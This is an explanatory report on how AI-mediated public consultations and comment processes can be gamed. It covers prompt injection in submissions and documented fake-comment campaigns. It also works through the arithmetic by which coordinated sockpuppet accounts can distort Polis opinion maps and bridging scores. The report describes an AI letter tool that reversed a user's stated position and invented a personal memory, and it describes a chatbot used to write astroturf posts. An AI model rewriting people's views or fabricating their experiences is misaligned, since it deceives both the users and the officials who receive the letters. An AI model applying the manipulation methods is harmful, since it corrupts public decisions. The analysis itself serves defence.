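# Manipulation and gaming of AI-mediated public input processes

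## What are AI-mediated public input processes, and where can they be gamed?

An AI-mediated public input process is a consultation or deliberation in which software groups, summarises, ranks or predicts participants' views before anyone decides on them. The organiser is the body that runs the process and publishes its result. A submission is any text a participant sends in, such as an opinion, a comment or a proposed rule. The software is now often a language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and can answer, sort and condense what it receives.

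Governments use these tools mainly to save reading time. British officials reviewing the water sector put more than 50,000 responses through an in-house program called Consult, which sorted them by theme in about two hours, according to government figures that Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* AI developers use the same kind of tools to learn which values the public would like their models to follow. It is still unsettled how well these tools work. Even *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper in favour of such systems, claims only that parts of them can work in carefully designed settings, and not yet reliably across deployments.

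People with a stake in the decision may also want to distort the input. How they can do so depends on what the organiser assumes, mostly that each account belongs to one person, that people vote as they really think, and that submitted text is only content, not instructions to the AI.

### One submission's route through the process

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The result was a constitution, a list of plain-language principles for training a language model. The two main accounts are Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post with an unusually frank list of the team's judgement calls, and Huang, Liao and colleagues' paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). One participant's submission, "Never sexually harass",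 can be traced through most of the process.

The team recruited 1,002 people through the survey company PureSpectrum, matching the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography. It had also considered social media advertisements, op-eds, its own contacts, and recruiting outward from groups such as Black in AI. Open advertising would have let anyone who saw it volunteer, so a campaign could have told its members to sign up. It is harder for a campaign to get its members into a purchased panel.

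Two multiple-choice questions then screened for familiarity with AI, admitting only people who said they had recently both discussed and read about "Generative AI/Chat GPT". Anthropic added this screen because confused participants in the pilots had written off-topic statements; it did not verify anyone's identity. The team collected only random IDs, not names, so the assumption of one person per account presumably rested on PureSpectrum's own checks. If that assumption fails, the process contains sockpuppets, or Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts run by a single actor posing as different people. Every later count is then a count of accounts, and the number of people using them is unknown.

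The participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add a statement only after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. Huang and colleagues credit this rule with reducing duplicates and nonsense. It is a weak barrier to sockpuppets, since a script could cast 30 votes in moments, and those votes would count.

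Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted, technically infeasible, or about product features instead of values. Where possible, the moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." About one in four statements, 275 in total, remained.

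When a language model reads submissions instead of a human moderator, a submission can carry a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as content to summarise. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system whose organisers try to prevent this by forbidding participants to address the model, tell it how to interpret anything, or mention AI at all. A separate language model screens for violations. This rule might suit a debate about bus lanes, but content and instructions are hardest to tell apart in consultations about AI. The rule would have excluded nearly every submission to Collective Constitutional AI, because a good submission there was a sentence about how an AI should behave.

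Participants then cast 38,252 votes (agree, disagree or pass), an average of at most about 139 for each of the 275 surviving statements. A few dozen people voting in bad faith on one statement could have changed its score substantially, if the platform had shown it to them. Anthropic mentions no such attempt. Its post says that it removed "invalid participants" but doesn't explain what made them invalid, though the code and the data from before and after the removal are public.

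Polis uses the votes to draw an opinion map, which groups participants by how they voted on one another's statements. This map had two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (That makes 1,094, not 1,002, apparently because the map predates the removals.) The team ranked statements by bridging (support from people who usually disagree) rather than by total support, so a statement had to do well in both groups to rank highly. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) identifies the hypothesis behind this ranking, which is that a statement counts as representative if people who are otherwise dissimilar endorse it. But the votes are the only evidence of dissimilarity, and a coordinated set of accounts can vote in a way that makes them look like a faction.

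The team set the cut-off to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95. It took the 95 highest-ranked public ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the number of places was fixed, any idea that false votes lifted onto the list would push another one off.

Three people then merged overlapping statements by hand, and the team reworded the results as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution included a principle about avoiding sexual harassment, so it kept our participant's idea but hardly any of the wording.

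Merging also weakens flooding, the tactic of sending so many submissions or votes for one position that it looks more widely held than it is. Forty versions of one idea become a single principle, but this also happens when they come from forty honest people who care about the same thing. Anthropic's team argued about this and was not sure afterwards that it had chosen correctly. In larger consultations, a language model does the merging, so the outcome depends on how the model handles repetition and phrasing, and on whether it follows planted instructions.

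Some newer systems add a step in which a language model drafts several collective statements and predicts, from what each participant wrote earlier, how that person would rate each draft. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine works along these lines. A model trained to predict how much a person would like or endorse a text is called a reward model. (Anthropic used a close relative in training, a "preference model" trained on a grader model's choices of which of two answers better fitted a principle.) This step depends on participants' sincerity as much as voting does. If participants overstate their positions in the early text, the predictions will describe people more extreme than the ones who took part.

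The last steps are publication and decision. Anthropic and its partner published the constitution, the anonymised votes and the code. That lets outsiders look for coordinated voting, but also gives future attackers real data to practise on. In the decision step, Anthropic trained a research model on the public constitution, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the clauses was used to train a deployed model.

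Ovadya and colleagues grade processes by how much power the public's answer has. At level 0 the company decides alone, at level 1 the public informs it, at level 2 the public's answer takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it, and at level 3 the answer is binding. Levels 4 and 5 transfer the power to start such processes and to design them. Collective Constitutional AI arguably sits at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues list robustness to adversaries among the qualities a process needs, and warn that moving up the levels without these qualities could bind an organisation to a poorly made decision. Revel and Pénigaud would not use the outputs of these processes for binding decisions. Keeping a process advisory lets the organiser reject a distorted result, but also lets it ignore an honest one.

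### What developers have done since

In OpenAI's main exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prepared prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

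OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. In the other, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the crowd's. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside, and it did not check the final versions with the participants. This process gives manipulators fewer openings than Polis does, because nobody can submit statements for others to vote on or rally supporters around a known text. But the second method uses the rankings to search automatically for better-fitting rules, and OpenAI concedes that people may find such automated parts harder to interpret.

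The same study also collected written criteria for judging answers, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released as a dataset. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10, and language-model classifiers cleaned the results, leaving around 15,000 items on 986 prompts. In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies adds points equal to the criterion's mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Nobody else rated the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so a person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 adds 10 points to the raw score. A shared criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average adds the same amount, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

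I know of no evidence that anyone has exploited this, and Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a diagnostic rather than a vote. In their follow-up test, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. But if a developer used the same formula to decide what a model should do, one account could have a lot of influence.

Anthropic has moved towards invited consultation. Its staff wrote *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which directly shapes how Claude behaves, with contributions from several Claude models and feedback from external reviewers. There were more than a dozen reviewers, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), and one of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not present the text as flowing from the governed. The company has since held talks with scholars,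 clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (Anthropic, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*). Askell, the lead author, told W Magazine that she hopes to get feedback from the main religious and political groups in the United States and then from other countries (*Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*).

Invitation-only conversations give neither sockpuppets nor the general public an obvious way in, and whoever chooses the participants has the power to tilt the outcome. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's investments, so mass input has not gone away.

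### Who might interfere, and what they need

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can reach. The candidates here include companies facing regulation, campaign groups, foreign states, people who enjoy wrecking things, and the organiser's own staff. Their aims differ, and so do the traces they leave:

- Promoting a view means making it look more popular than it is, or getting its wording into the final text.
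- Suppressing a view means voting it down, having moderators delete it, or keeping it out of the summary.
- Diverting the topic means filling the process with some other question, so that reviewers and software spend their effort there.
- Discrediting the process means making its result look fake, whatever the result is.

The last aim is probably the easiest to achieve, because the attacker can succeed by getting caught. Once an organiser admits that some of the input was false, everyone who dislikes the outcome has a reason to reject it. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that AI could delegitimise public consent "pretty quickly" unless there is some limit on how much each citizen can submit.

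*Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes that developers and citizens keep revising a model's principles together, tests two attacks by participants. A capture attack tries to take over the content. A dilution attack floods the review process with fake claims of disagreement. In the tests, the dilution attack got no harmful content admitted, but it clogged the review. An organiser who checks only whether harmful content reached the final document would miss this harm.

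An attacker can pursue any of these aims with only an ordinary participant's access. They can open extra accounts, vote insincerely, flood the process and plant instructions in a submission. They can also study how Polis works by running their own copy, because it is open source.

Access to the system itself gives far more control for far less effort. Whoever has it can choose the seed statements, set the cut-off, swap the summarising model or edit its instructions. In Collective Constitutional AI, one organisation's moderators openly removed three-quarters of the statements and gave their reasons. A dishonest moderator in the same position would have had more influence than a large number of sockpuppets. Identity checks do nothing about a dishonest organiser. That threat calls for defences such as published moderation logs, which do little about fake participants.

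### Mobilisation and manipulation

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, warns organisers who fear manipulation against treating every organised group as an attack. Its *Gaming Polis* says that extremism is not gaming, and that a crowd arriving from one opinion camp is "extremely valuable". The organiser may know less than it thinks about the crowd's opinions and how they compare with everyone else's, and its members may never have encountered the other side's views.

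The same page calls many possible attacks "trivial to detect in the underlying data" but doesn't describe them, to avoid speeding up an arms race. That is understandable, but readers have to take the claim on trust. The line about camps can be assessed without those details, but a large turnout from one camp shows only what that camp thinks. It is weak evidence of the camp's share of the population unless the organiser controlled recruitment.

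One way to distinguish mobilisation from manipulation is that mobilisation changes who takes part, while manipulation gives the organiser false information about who is speaking, how many there are, or what they believe.

A form letter signed by 5,000 supporters is mobilisation if each of them is a real person who holds the view and chose to send it. The identical wording isn't deceptive as long as the consultation organiser reads the letters as 5,000 endorsements of one argument. An organiser who reads them as 5,000 independently formed arguments has made its own mistake. If a company paid for the campaign and hid its role to make the letters look spontaneous, the campaign is astroturfing, because it misrepresents where the letters came from even though the signatures are real.

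A comment that a real person submits but an AI wrote is harder to judge. If the person read the text and means it, they used the model as a scribe or translator, and rejecting the comment would penalise people who write badly or in a second language. The comment might still break the rules in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which call for opinions from personal reasoning. I would draw the line at whether the person knows what the comment claims and stands by it. If the model invents a personal experience to strengthen the case, the organiser receives false evidence, even when the person sincerely holds the position.

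Delegation makes it even less clear that people endorse what is submitted in their name. *Habermolt* (2026) studies a platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and warns that agents which misrepresent those users could quietly distort the outcome while participation appears broad. The users are real and consented to take part, but may never have seen the sentences counted as their opinions. AI also makes it easier to produce submissions. Britain already has an AI tool for objecting to planning applications, as Schmitz pointed out to Stokel-Walker. His remedy, one say per citizen, would still let a person use a scribe but would stop one person from filing two hundred objections.

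A comment sent in someone's name without consent counts as manipulation wherever one draws the line. Even if the named person agrees with it, the comment is false because it reports participation that never took place. It can also be the hardest of the three to spot from the text, which may be identical to what a willing supporter signed. The surest way to check is to ask the person named, which an organiser cannot do if it collected only random IDs.

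## Has public input already been faked at scale?

Yes, since at least 2017, companies and individuals in the United States have filed millions of comments under invented names or the names of people who never agreed to it. Most of the documented cases come from ordinary consultations, where officials read or counted the comments themselves, so they show much less about how software handles fake comments than about how those comments get in.

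### Net neutrality and Medicaid, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or favouring particular traffic. The FCC received about 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

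Both sides used fake comments. The Attorney General's report traced about 8.5 million to a repeal campaign funded by large broadband companies, whose contractors submitted comments under real people's names without their approval. About 9.3 million more supported net neutrality under invented names, and a 19-year-old college student produced most of these with automated software. According to The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, the industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", and it worked. That is doubtful, because the FCC had proposed the repeal before anyone commented on it. The comments may have made the decision easier to defend without causing it. New York later fined some of the firms involved, which Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized as far too light a penalty.

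Researchers had already tried to remove fake comments from the docket (the public file of comments on a proposal) by examining the text. Most of the comments came from crude search-and-replace, which swaps a few words in the same base text each time. After the researchers removed the likely fakes, 800,000 comments remained, and the vast majority supported net neutrality, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?*. Route Fifty also reports 17 million comments for repeal, which is incompatible with 9.3 million fake comments against it.

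Searching for repeated wording can also wrongly discard form letters that real people chose to send. Common Dreams reported that the campaign group Fight for the Future gathered more than 1.6 million comments on net neutrality and filed them all with the FCC in one day. In a log of arrival times, this filing would look much like a bot attack.

In 2019 Michael Weiss, then a senior at Harvard College, tested whether machine-written comments would escape this sort of check. He chose a federal website that was collecting public comments on Idaho's request for a waiver from the rules of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted more than 1,000 different comments of 75 to 100 words, written with a text generator based on OpenAI's work. Most opposed the waiver, but he made some supportive or neutral for realism, and some described invented family experiences.

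Weiss, a student using language models available in 2019, generated more than half of the 1,810 comments that the site received for the federal docket. The site eventually blocked one of the internet addresses he was using but kept accepting comments from the others. He then withdrew all his comments, so the test did not measure whether they would have swayed anyone.

### The South Coast air district, June 2025

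The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that an item on the board's agenda usually draws only a handful of comments (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*). These two rules drew more than 20,000 opposing comments. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

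The comments came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that the company had approached over half a million people in the region from its own database. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, an opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or what it cost.

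District staff grew suspicious of the number of messages, and then of the messages themselves. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, as Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. This doesn't prove impersonation, since a badly filled template would explain the email to Nastri, and a platform might well send all its users' messages from one address.

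The district's cybersecurity team therefore contacted 172 of the named senders (roughly 175, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*) to ask whether they had sent the letters. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had, and three said they knew nothing about the letter sent in their name.

Later accounts describe those five people's responses differently. The Los Angeles Times reported that at least three people denied writing the comments. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's statewide air regulator, wrote in an opinion article for the Los Angeles Times that a majority of respondents had denied it. Both are correct, because three is a majority of five. But an AI-generated summary under Nichols's article changes this to a majority of the named commenters, which nobody found.

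The five were not a random sample of the whole batch. Almost no one the team contacted replied, and people whose names had been misused may have had more reason to answer than people who had half-heartedly agreed to a form email. Even if the sample had been random, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorised letters would run from about 15% to about 95%. The district declined to draw a conclusion about the batch.

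Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that the three may have forgotten after nearly a year. That is possible, but he has an interest in saying so. When the newspaper asked how CiviClick had found the senders and produced the comments, he cited confidentiality agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether the other 20,000 consented.

AI's role is even less clear. Government Technology reprinted the newspaper's first version under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which claimed more than the evidence supported, since the reporters had written that they did not know how the campaign used AI. After publication, Clevinger contacted them to say that AI had not written these letters, although other clients were using the tool and the product had AI features for tasks such as describing a campaign's web page.

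CiviClick advertises an automatic message generator with randomised wording, according to Wilkins in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. The district never established that AI wrote the comments, but the evidence does support the conclusion that there was an enormous organised campaign with at least three apparent impersonations.

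It is also unclear whether the campaign changed the vote. The Los Angeles Times, relying on agency insiders, wrote that it "almost certainly" had an influence. Klink, a consultant, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was promoting his own campaign and had every reason to exaggerate. In his statement to the newspaper, he described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

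The board was under other pressure too. A US attorney had warned it that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and a federal appeals court had struck down the city of Berkeley's gas ban in 2023. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost, which board member Janet Nguyen also gave as her reason for voting no. The rules' supporters had sent thousands of comments of their own, according to a press release reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Two members switching sides would have reversed the 7–5 vote, so a modest influence could have been enough to decide it. No board member has attributed their vote to the emails.

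### North Carolina, the Bay Area and Ohio

A month after the South Coast vote, CiviClick's software delivered another wave of emails, this time to the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina. The messages supported a plan by the energy company Williams to add 24 miles of pipe to its Transco gas pipeline. Commissioner Dan Besse put the number at 1,000 to 1,500, Soraghan (2025) reported in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*. The emails were nearly identical, one came from an address beginning "sexdemon", and some arrived at 3 a.m.

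The commissioners discovered the problem when they replied to the messages. Besse said in an interview for Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) that the only people who responded to him said they had not sent the message. Don Martin, the Republican chairman, told Williams's representative that people had asked him why he was emailing them.

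Williams gave two conflicting explanations. A spokesperson told Soraghan that residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page, after a chance to check the draft. But Mike Atchie, a Williams community relations employee, told the board that senders had opted in on a "holistic basis" to supporting energy infrastructure, and he did not confirm that they had agreed to this message. If Atchie's version is right, emails went out in the names of people who may never have heard of the project. Clevinger called his company merely "a conduit".

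The board of four Republicans and three Democrats voted unanimously for a resolution asking federal regulators to deny the permit unless they resolved the county's safety and environmental concerns. Besse had doubted that he had even four votes. The resolution also rested on safety, environmental harm and electricity rates, and Besse told Soraghan that the emails were not the only cause of the outcome. Still, he and Martin said on the record that the emails had damaged their trust in the company. This is the only one of these cases in which decision-makers themselves described the campaign's effect, which was to hurt its own side.

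The Bay Area case involves fewer documented impersonations than its publicity suggests. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business group called the Bay Area Council, used a platform named Speak4 to email board members of the regional air district, asking for more study of the economic effects of its rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 were sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). The total number of impersonations could be higher.

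Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but nobody has shown that AI wrote these letters. The Council denies using AI to send them, according to iEnergeia's *Σκάνδαλο με επιστολές AI για τους θερμοσίφωνες αερίου* (2026), a second-hand account on a Greek news site. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not say what the money was for. The Chronicle had already exposed the emails by then, so the donation doesn't show who paid for the emails.

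In the spring of 2026 the district's staff proposed delaying its rule on gas water heaters by a year, and the Council claimed victory. On 4 November the board kept the rule, with a new start date of January 2028 and some flexibility for poorer households, and the Sierra Club claimed victory too. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) reports 9,394 petition signatures, 1,262 personalised messages and 10,000 phone calls on the group's side. This was also a mass campaign, but if the Sierra Club's figures are right, it was legitimate in the sense that real people knew what they were endorsing. The 85 emails look insignificant by comparison, but they went privately to board members, so opponents could not see or answer them.

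The numbers were smaller still in Ohio, where Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm. Its vice president found at least 34 public comments in which people apparently gave false names or falsely claimed to live in the county, as Kowalski (2026) reported in *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?*. The developer had an obvious interest in finding them, but Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project* describes a check by reporters at Canary Media, Kowalski's outlet. They compared the names with voter and address records and could confirm only one, whose email then bounced. A missing record may mean that a name is false but doesn't prove it, since real people can be absent from voter rolls.

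The state's siting board refused the permit in March 2026, citing "consistent and substantial opposition" from local governments and nearby residents (Kowalski, 2026, *Ohio Blocks Big Solar Farm, Despite Apparently Fake Public Comments*). The local governments' opposition was real, but the 34 apparently fake comments may have made residents look more hostile than they were. It is impossible to tell from the ruling how much weight the board gave them.

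The British service for objecting to planning applications could mislead officials even when its users are real and their opinions sincere. According to a one-sentence description in Planning Magazine, a citizen registers an objection to housing projects, and the system automatically sends it to every project under review. If that is accurate, a planning officer could mistake one person's general dislike of building for many considered local objections. No reports of impersonation through this service have surfaced.

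### How many people commented?

Recognising a flood of comments requires knowing the usual number, which varies enormously. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the comments published on regulations.gov, the website where most US federal agencies collect them. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A few dockets account for much of this, and a docket rarely reaches six figures. The 20,000 comments at South Coast would make a busy but unremarkable federal docket, but they were thousands of times the usual number for a regional board used to a handful. It therefore takes far fewer comments to flood a local body, and local bodies presumably have fewer staff to investigate.

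Two federal dockets in 2026 show how hard it can be to count faked comments. In the first, the Department of Labor received roughly 47,000 comments on its proposal to make it easier for 401(k) retirement plans to invest in private equity and cryptocurrency. Bloomberg found that about 12,000 of the supportive comments followed five templates, lacked addresses and arrived in nearly equal daily numbers from 29 April to 5 May, then stopped. At least two bore the names of dead people, and several living people disowned comments in their names, according to The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call*. One man quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* said "That's not my mom" of a comment filed months after his mother's death.

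The even daily tallies are strong evidence of a single automated source, because real supporters don't organise themselves into equal batches. They do not prove that all 12,000 names were stolen. Nothing here points to a language model either, because five fixed templates are cruder than the search-and-replace method used in 2017. Three members of Congress have asked the Attorney General and the FBI to investigate.

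The second dispute was over the number of comments. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, proposed letting political appointees decide which research the government funds. McKenzie (2026) reported that when comments closed on 13 July, the official counter stood at 496,769 and just over 50,000 comments had been published. Four days earlier, the counter had been at about 98,900, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*.

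Two analysts argue in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (presentofcoding, 2026) that most of the half million comments counted on the proposal probably never existed as separate comments. Anyone who uploaded an attachment to regulations.gov could state how many people or organisations it represented, and the website added that number to the total. The analysts tested this on an unrelated notice about public lands that had 310 comments, submitting one attachment on behalf of 999,999 entities, the most the form allows. The next day the notice showed more than a million comments. The analysts also compared the dates when OMB received and posted comments, and found no room for a backlog of 450,000.

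The test proves that one person could inflate the figure, but not that anybody lied about the OMB rule. An association that honestly uploads a petition with 100,000 signatures raises the count as much as a false claim of 100,000 comments. A researcher replying under the post had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organisations. He would let established organisations keep filing in bulk, because otherwise they will send their members to the website one at a time and overwhelm officials with duplicates. In his view, 496,769 could be close to the number of people who signed something even if it is far from the number of submissions. Checking this would require seeing the attachments behind the jump. Marcum and Paine report that the website's operator has since closed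 the loophole.

The direction of opinion in this docket doesn't depend on the total number of comments. About 94% of the roughly 51,000 published comments opposed the rule, and only about 16% of all comments were form letters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*.

### Where AI's part is clear

Apart from Weiss's experiment, the clearest evidence that AI has falsified someone's opinion is a single letter. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, urging them to write to the state's attorney general, who was suing to block Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. A documentary researcher visited the group's website and typed a 14-word message thanking him for working to block the merger. The software returned a letter in her name that asked him to drop his opposition and included a memory,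 which she had never described, of struggling to find work. She published her account in The Contrarian with a screenshot of what she had typed.

The letter would have gone out only if she had pressed "send". Tanner Kelly, founder of the company behind the software, calls such letters "AI-assisted" and says the tool helps people tell their real stories. But a hurried user could easily send one unread, and the attorney general's office would receive a false view from a real constituent with a working email address. Checking that the sender exists would not catch this. One person's experience doesn't show how often this happens, and a lobbying campaign aimed at a lawsuit is not a formal consultation.

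AI developers sometimes have evidence of AI authorship that recipients lack. Anthropic found that a pro-government operator in Kenya had used Claude to write batches of exactly 50 posts for X, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment. The posts failed to reach or influence real people, according to Anthropic's findings as reported in The Standard's *How Claude AI was misused to amplify praise for CS Wandayi*. The proof of AI authorship came from the operator's own sessions with Claude, whereas the recipients of the Californian emails had only the finished text, from which authorship is much harder to establish.

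### Do numbers move decisions?

US law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive, as Marcum and Paine point out, and the Department of Labor says it reviews the substance of comments, not their number or who sent them. If agencies always did this, flooding would waste officials' time but change little. However, research suggests that volume has some influence. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from a study of mass comment campaigns, presents evidence that agencies are more likely to address concerns about distributive justice when more people raise them. The study's author also thinks pressure campaigns probably affect how members of Congress behave. But an agency can discuss a concern in the text of a rule without changing the rule, and large campaigns often come with lobbying, money and press coverage that could have the same effect.

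Fake comments can do damage even when they change no votes. Plummer warned in Planning Magazine that the more AI comments arrive, the less credible all comments become, and that new safeguards may discourage people from taking part.

None of these reports describes a confirmed manipulation of a public process on AI values. The closest thing to a natural target was the US Federal Trade Commission's consultation on "ideological" distortion in AI systems, which closed on 31 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) covers constitutional objections to the proposal and mentions no tampering. The absence of reports is weak reassurance, because in most of the cases above somebody found the fakes by contacting the named senders or their families, which outsiders could not do with the random IDs from Anthropic's constitution exercise.

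## What can coordinated accounts do to an opinion map?

Polis, the platform used for Anthropic's constitution exercise, lets organisers accept votes without a login. The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity* acknowledges that anyone with a private browsing window can then vote as often as they like. Requiring a Facebook or Twitter login only slows people down in creating fake accounts. How much those accounts can change the results depends on how Polis turns votes into groups, and groups into a ranking.

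### From votes to groups

Polis stores votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, recording agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most participants leave cells empty, and the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, according to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' account of the method. The software leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, so a sockpuppet needs about seven votes to appear on the map. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports an exception for people who voted on every available statement.

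The table has too many columns to draw, so Polis reduces it to two dimensions with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then a second direction at right angles to it, and gives each person a position on both. In a Taiwanese consultation about Uber in 2015, the first direction separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second had more to do with regulation and captured 6.2%, so the map left out about 72% of the variation.

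Accounts that vote in unison create the kind of pattern this method is designed to find. If a fraction f of all accounts casts identical votes, at a distance d from everyone else's average, they add f(1 − f)d² to the variance along the line between them and the others. Suppose 30 fake accounts join 200 real participants and differ from the real average by one point on each of ten statements. They add 0.13 × 0.87 × 10, or about 1.1, which is slightly more than the variance of 1 from a single statement that splits real participants evenly. A bloc that votes this way on many statements could plausibly dominate a weak second direction, though nobody seems to have measured how many accounts that would take.

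Polis then corrects for people who voted on few statements, because the filled-in averages pull them towards the centre. It multiplies their position by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. With 128 statements, the median in Gelauff's data, someone with seven votes ends up more than four times as far from the centre as before. Small and colleagues admit that this can overcorrect, because Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first. An account with only a few votes can therefore end up far from the centre.

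The last step is k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats. Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters, then combines them into between two and five groups. It uses the number of groups with the best silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the next nearest. Polis switches to a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row, so that the picture doesn't keep changing.

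Gelauff found two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations that reported a number of groups. Each calculation starts from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without that history, he got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct, but the discrepancy is uncomfortable for an organiser because both numbers come from the same votes.

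### Two statements under attack

Polis uses the groups to calculate group-informed consensus, its measure of bridging. For each group, it estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the results across all groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* and the 2021 paper give the same formula, although the paper calls it group-aware consensus. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted and stop a few early votes from producing an extreme score. As written, the formula counts passes as votes, so a pass lowers the score just as a disagree does.

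Suppose 80 of 100 voters in group A support a statement, and 30 of 100 in group B. Group A's figure is 81/102, or 0.79, and group B's is 31/102, or 0.30. Their product gives the statement a score of 0.24. If 40 fake accounts then end up in group B and all agree with the statement, B's figure rises to 71/142, or 0.50, and the score rises to 0.40, although the share of B's real members who support it is still 30%.

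If the same 40 accounts were placed in group A, the score would rise only to 0.26. To promote a statement, sockpuppets therefore have to pass as members of the group that dislikes it, which means voting like that group on almost everything else. Polis can make this easier, because when the organiser switches on the full visualisation, participants can click on a group and see which statements set it apart.

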